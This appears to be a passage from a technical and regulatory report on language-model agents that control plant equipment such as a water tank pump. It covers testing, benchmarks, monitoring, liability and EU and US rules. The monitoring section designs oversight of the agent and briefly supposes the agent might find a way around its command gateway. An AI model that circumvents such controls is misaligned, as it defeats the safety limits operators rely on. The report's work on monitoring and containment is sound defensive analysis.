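Each change also resets the count of running hours used as statistical evidence. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, no version runs for more than about 2,190 hours, so running time alone can never show that a version issues fewer than 12 dangerous commands a year. Tests of the gateway, the PLC and the level trip stay valid when the model changes, which is another reason to rely on them.

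Richard and colleagues recommend that evidence have an owner and defined conditions for when it expires. For the tank, the evidence could expire after a year, or sooner if anyone changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the gateway's rules, or if customers' demand leaves the range in the trial. The agent would then go back to only proposing flows while engineers repeat the simulated faults and attacks and run the new version beside the plant. They should keep the old version available if the vendor allows it.

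Vendors may change a cloud model without notice. Engineers can catch such changes by running a copy of the agent, with no connection to the plant, on the same 20 recorded situations every night. Some variation is normal, but if the copy proposes about twice the flow it has proposed for months in the same situation, they should ask the vendor what has changed.

### What current benchmarks measure

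Published benchmarks can help a plant decide which models to try. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, ranks benchmarks by how realistic they are. In the least realistic, a model answers fixed questions, and a high score shows only that it can write plausible text about operations. In more realistic benchmarks, the model acts in a sandbox or on a live testbed.

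*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on industrial maintenance questions that require them to find and combine equipment records. The benchmark began with more than 140 questions. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) counts 467 scenarios and reports a completion rate of about 65% for GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both models are long out of date, and the tasks are suited to testing an agent that reads or advises, not one that sends commands.

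*PLCWorld* tests models closer to the machinery, by having them write programs that control simulated machines. GPT-5.5's programs succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Kim and colleagues score safety separately because a program can finish its task while breaking a safety rule. On the hard motion-control tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the runs. Each model wrote three separate programs per task, without tools or feedback, so an agent that can test and revise its program might do better. Nobody has compared the simulated machines with measurements from real ones.

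*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building engineering projects that practitioners had already finished, such as calibrating an energy model. The agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers 84. An agent took nine minutes and cost $0.58 per run, while the engineers reported taking between 8 and 160 hours. The agents' scores depended heavily on how the task was worded, averaging 27 points with the engineers' original requests and 75 with a structured version. The benchmark has only eight pilot projects so far, and they produce documents and models, so a reviewer can catch mistakes before they affect a building.

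There is little evidence from buildings in operation. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models for heating, ventilation and cooling. Four reached pilot level, and none reported sustained operation. The review rated no study as ready for use now, three as near-term and 63 as research only.

Household benchmarks have more tasks. *SMH-Bench* (2026) has 1,100 of them in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85.2% on average. The highest score for setting up automatic rules, such as lights that respond to motion, was only 70.7%. Errors do the most harm in this kind of task, because a wrong rule keeps running after the resident has forgotten it. *SimuHome* (2025) also simulates the effects of devices over time, such as a room warming slowly,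 which the earlier household benchmarks it reviewed did not do. *SmartBench* (2026) uses 4,400 samples to test whether models notice abnormal device states. Most of its 13 models did poorly, and those that noticed a problem often couldn't explain it.

These household scores don't measure harm. An agent that fails 15% of its tasks gets the same score whether it leaves a lamp on or a door unlocked. Researchers also avoid dangerous devices, for good reason. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a test home with dummy devices and some real ones, such as a light, but nothing critical. A technically skilled owner can copy that setup and watch what the agent does with a dummy lock before deciding whether to connect a real one.

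### Monitoring after release

Testing continues after the agent has its full authority, because some conditions missing from the trial arise only in normal operation. For each request, the log should record the time, the person who asked, the level reading, the gateway's decision, the value sent, the flow a minute later, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. The plant should give the agent its own identity in the logs and store them where the agent can't write to them. ASD's ACSC also advises holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

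Someone then has to look for drift, which can start in the agent or in the plant. If a new housing estate raises demand from 10 to 14, a flow of 10 no longer keeps the tank's level steady, so the agent's behaviour from the trial is wrong even though the agent hasn't changed. CISA recommends setting safe operating bounds that reveal such drift and holding regular reviews with operators and vendors.

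A rise in refused commands is an early sign of trouble. If the agent sends 50 commands a day and the gateway refused 2% of them during the trial, about seven refusals a week are normal. If refusals are independent, chance alone would produce 15 or more in fewer than one week in a hundred, so 15 is a reasonable threshold for investigating. A sudden fall to zero is also worth investigating, because someone may have loosened a rule or the agent may have found a way around the gateway.

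Near misses give more information than accidents because there are more of them. If operators stop nine out of ten dangerous flows, there are nine near misses for every flow that only the level trip can stop. The plant should count each time the tank passes 91 during a fill, an operator takes over, or the gateway catches a stuck sensor. Operators will report these events only if doing so doesn't get them into trouble.

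ASD's ACSC recommends restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. The tank's thresholds could look like this.

| Event | Authority afterwards |
|---|---|
| 15 or more refusals in a week | Propose for approval |
| The tank passes 91 during a fill by the agent | Propose for approval |
| The model, prompt or tools differ from the tested version | Propose for approval until re-tested |
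| The log stops recording | Read only, with the flow back at 10 |
| The level trip operates, or a flow above the limit reaches the PLC | None |

The gateway should make these reductions in the agent's authority automatically, because nobody will meet to approve them in the middle of the night. A named person who has read the log should decide when to restore it. If the agent loses authority for the same reason three times in a year, the plant should make the lower level permanent or give the job to the PLC.

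## Who is responsible and which rules apply

The plant owner decides when to restore the authority of the agent at the tank, but did not train the model, write the agent or build the PLC. Five parties can contribute to a single flow setting: the plant owner, the integrator (the firm that connects the parts), the equipment vendor, the agent vendor and the model developer. Laws divide the duties among them only roughly, so contracts have to settle the details. A good starting point is to give each duty to the party that can change what the duty covers.

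| Party | What it controls | Its duties |
|---|---|---|
| Plant owner | Whether to connect the agent, and with what authority | Analyse the hazards, maintain the level trip, train operators, stop the agent |
| Integrator | Tools, gateway rules and network routes | List every command the agent can send, and test them on the real PLC |
| Equipment vendor | Software in the PLC and drive, and any remote service | Fix flaws, document units and limits, disclose built-in AI features |
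| Agent vendor | Prompt, memory and choice of model | Announce changes, keep logs, withdraw faulty versions |
| Model developer | The model | Publish known weaknesses, announce replacements, keep old versions available for a time |

Each company also needs to decide who is responsible for each duty. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a code for developers of general-purpose models. The code separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A water works could use the same division, with its board overseeing the risk, the operations manager owning it, a control engineer monitoring the agent, and somebody outside the project checking their work.

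### One overflow, five explanations

Suppose the PLC expects flows in litres per second, and the agent has always converted 20 cubic metres an hour to 5.6 before sending it. The integrator thought the numbers were in cubic metres an hour and set the gateway to reject anything above 20.

On Thursday the model developer replaces the model. On Friday the new version sends the value 20 without converting it, and the PLC runs the pump at its maximum of 70. The tank holds 80 and overflows 20 minutes later. Technicians have taken the level trip out of service for a test, and the only operator on shift is busy with a burst main. The water floods a row of basements.

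The model developer can say that it sold a general model and did not know about the tank. The agent vendor did not change its own software. The integrator's tests all passed in spring, the PLC executed a valid command, and the owner relied on specialists. All five explanations can be true because nobody had agreed to announce a new model, confirm the unit or disconnect the agent during the trip test.

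| What went wrong | Contract term or plant rule | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed without notice | 30 days' notice; the old version stays available for 90 days | Model version in every log entry |
| The parties assumed different units | The integrator signs a list of commands with units and limits, and repeats the tests after changes | Test results from the real PLC |
| The agent kept its authority during the trip test | The owner withdraws it before anyone disables a protective device | Work permit showing the time of withdrawal |
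| The parties dispute what the agent sent | The agent vendor hands over its records within 24 hours | A gateway log that the owner stores |
| The damage exceeds what a vendor must pay | Liability limits and insurance that match the worst overflow in the hazard analysis | The insurer's written acceptance of the agent |

Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. For an agent that costs €2,000 a month, the cap is €24,000, which is less than the cost of many basement repairs. The owner should require contractors to get written permission before using their own agents for remote support. The EU's AI Act provides for free, voluntary model contract terms, according to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. These may eventually help with drafting contracts.

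### When an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Recital 55* explains that these include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity because their failure could endanger many people. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, a system falls into this category only if it is intended as a safety component, helps to run one of these services, and is used by an organisation that a government has designated a "critical entity". Governments had to identify these entities by 17 July 2026, according to Better Regulation's text of *Article 6 Identification of critical entities*. The same agent on the same kind of tank could therefore be high-risk at a city utility that has been designated but not at a village utility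 that hasn't.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July. The definition now covers a component that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

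This definition probably excludes an agent that only forecasts water demand, but it clearly covers one that the plant relies on to stop the pump before an overflow. The agent that sets flows between 10 and 20 is harder to classify, because its purpose is to save electricity but its failure can cause a flood. The owner's best argument for excluding it is that a separate level trip would prevent the flood. The Commission's draft examples, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, partly support this argument by excluding a grid-forecasting system whose core safety functions are handled separately. But they include a system that adjusts traffic lights, which, like the agent, acts on equipment directly.

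Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. On that reading, an AI pressure sensor in a water network is a safety component, as the draft examples confirm, but an agent that runs the pump might not be. The examples are also not fully consistent. They list AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support operators' decisions, in slightly different words, under both the high-risk systems and the excluded ones.

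Splitting the work among several agents, or requiring human approval, may not change the classification. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reads the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) as covering agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Addleshaw Goddard, another firm, reads the draft as saying that human involvement does not by itself exempt a system. The draft notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor.

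### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The provider is usually the company that sells the system under its own name. It has to manage the system's risks, document and test the system, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to check the system before sale.

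The plant owner is normally the deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties, which include following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it and keeping logs for at least six months. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, the owner must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. After a serious incident, the owner must inform the provider first.

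An owner can unintentionally become a provider by changing a system's purpose. For example, a waterworks that buys a general office assistant and uses it as a tank's overflow protection takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must then give the waterworks technical documents, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. Buyers should check the contract for such a clause, because it removes their right to this help.

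The Omnibus also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model and tools. Free open-source tools are exempt, but open-source general-purpose models are not. If the agent reaches the pump through an open-source tool server, the agent's provider can't count on help from the server's developer. A company that breaks these cooperation rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with lower maximums for small companies.

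None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent that a private water company connects in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. It is unclear whether switching to a new model counts as a significant change.

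Every organisation that uses AI at work already has a milder duty to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that residents who let an agent run their own heating have no deployer duties.

### Machinery, connected products and liability

Other EU laws affect the tank sooner than the AI Act does.

| Law | What applies in early December 2026 | What comes next |
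|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Staff understanding of AI, since 2 February 2025 | High-risk duties on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Nothing for most manufacturers; the 2006 directive still applies | Most duties on 20 January 2027, AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents, since 11 September 2026 | All other duties on 11 December 2027 |
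| Product Liability Directive | The older rules | New rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 |

The Machinery Regulation covers motor-driven pumps and industrial robots. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. It also treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine, including by digital means, as its manufacturer. An integrator could therefore count as the manufacturer if its agent creates a hazard that calls for new protection. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

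The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, from PLCs to thermostats. Manufacturers will have to design them securely and fix flaws during a support period, which is normally at least five years. Smart door locks are in a stricter class. The Act covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs it to work, but it generally does not cover an agent that another company runs in its own cloud and connects to the product.

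The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A resident whose home floods because of a defective agent could claim compensation from the agent's manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so the water works would depend on its contracts to recover its own losses.

### Mandatory and voluntary rules in the United States

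The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act. NIST's guide and the two sets of joint guidance that CISA helped write are voluntary for private plants, so the binding rules depend on the sector.

The power grid has the most detailed rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid, which become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Fines can exceed a million dollars per violation per day. The standards restrict who can reach control systems and how utilities change them, whether or not AI is involved. A FERC action effective 26 May 2026 dealt with revised standards for virtualisation and other new technologies. FERC was concerned that utilities could excuse themselves from some requirements by stating that a system could not meet them, so it told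 NERC to write clear criteria for this exception.

CIP-010 requires utilities to record a baseline of each covered system's software and settings and to control changes to it, but this can miss changes to language models. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can update a model, and so change how a tool behaves, without altering the baseline. Ampyx sells consulting to utilities, but its point follows from what the baseline records. If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, updating it doesn't change the software on the utility's own computers.

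No mandatory federal rule appears to address language-model agents that control equipment in real time. NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but it isn't binding. An older NERC rule may matter more because it requires utilities to staff certain real-time control desks with certified human operators, so an agent can't simply replace them.

Nuclear plants must protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response against cyberattack, and they need the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval for changes that exceed set limits. These rules apply whether or not a system uses AI. The commission has been rewriting many of its regulations under a 2025 presidential order, so operators should check the current text before relying on older summaries.

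American water utilities have far fewer obligations. Federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to automated systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. It doesn't require a gateway, a level trip or any limit on an agent. States can add their own requirements. They can also audit utilities, though an audit alone imposes no requirements. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a report that New York audited its utilities' use of AI and cited risk in a "growing dependency".

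### What the technical standards allow

Safety and security standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them, but courts and insurers often use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety functions, lists AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" for software that meets safety integrity level 2 or above. Anyone who uses it at those levels has to justify the choice in detail. Under the standard, engineers should specify a safety function completely and show that the software carries it out, which nobody can do for a language model.

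ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no known methods suffice. It also distinguishes uses of AI by how they relate to the safety function. An agent that decides when to stop a pump before an overflow is part of that function, and a language model in this role would probably fall into the third class. If the agent only sets the flow and a separate trip stops the pump, the agent is not part of the safety function but can still affect how often the trip has to act. The report contains no requirements, so no product can comply with it. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

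The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems and divides the work by role. Separate parts apply to plant owners, to integrators and maintenance firms, and to product suppliers, but the series has no separate role for a model developer. Its requirements for components depend on the security level the plant chooses and include:

- identifying people and, at higher levels, other software before giving them access;
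- limiting each user to the permitted actions;
- checking the form and content of inputs that affect control;
- recording security events;
- setting outputs to a predetermined state when normal operation fails.

A gateway with setpoints that expire fits the last requirement well. Input checks protect the agent less, because a forged work order can be well-formed. A certificate under IEC 62443 is therefore good evidence about a PLC or a gateway, but weak evidence about how a language model will respond to the text it reads.

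### The case for and against stricter rules

Many engineers and companies think existing safety law is enough. They argue that a waterworks must prevent floods whatever tool sets the flow, and that a pump can be dangerous with or without AI. The EU partly accepted this argument when it moved AI requirements for machinery into machinery law to avoid overlapping duties. Rules tied to the word "AI" can also miss the hazard, as the difficulty of classifying the agent at the tank suggests.

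BSA, which represents business software companies, argues for narrower rules in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It wants the customer who chooses a high-risk use to be responsible for it. It would exclude systems that cannot act directly and whose outputs a person reviews. It also wants a statement in the vendor's contract to be enough to keep a general-purpose product out of the high-risk category.

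A vendor can't know every use of a general tool. But BSA's members sell such tools, and its proposal would leave the duties with a small water utility that can't inspect the model or delay an update. The exclusion for reviewed outputs also depends on operators having time to review them properly.

Supporters of stricter rules can argue that the people whose basements flooded can't negotiate the agent's contract, and that there is commercial pressure to shorten tests. But strict rules can also create risks. If every software change needed outside approval, plants might run versions with known flaws for months, and small plants might let staff use unapproved agents instead of paying for an approved one.

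Existing safety law seems largely sufficient for a single agent behind fixed limits and a separate trip, provided that somebody enforces it. It is weaker where it relies on operators knowing when their control system has changed, or where it covers only one product at a time. If vendors had been required to announce model changes, the water works could have repeated its tests before Friday. Near-miss reports would let operators of other plants learn about the unit error before it caused a flood there. Somebody would also have to assess 100,000 heaters under one agent service as a single system, even if each heater meets every product rule.
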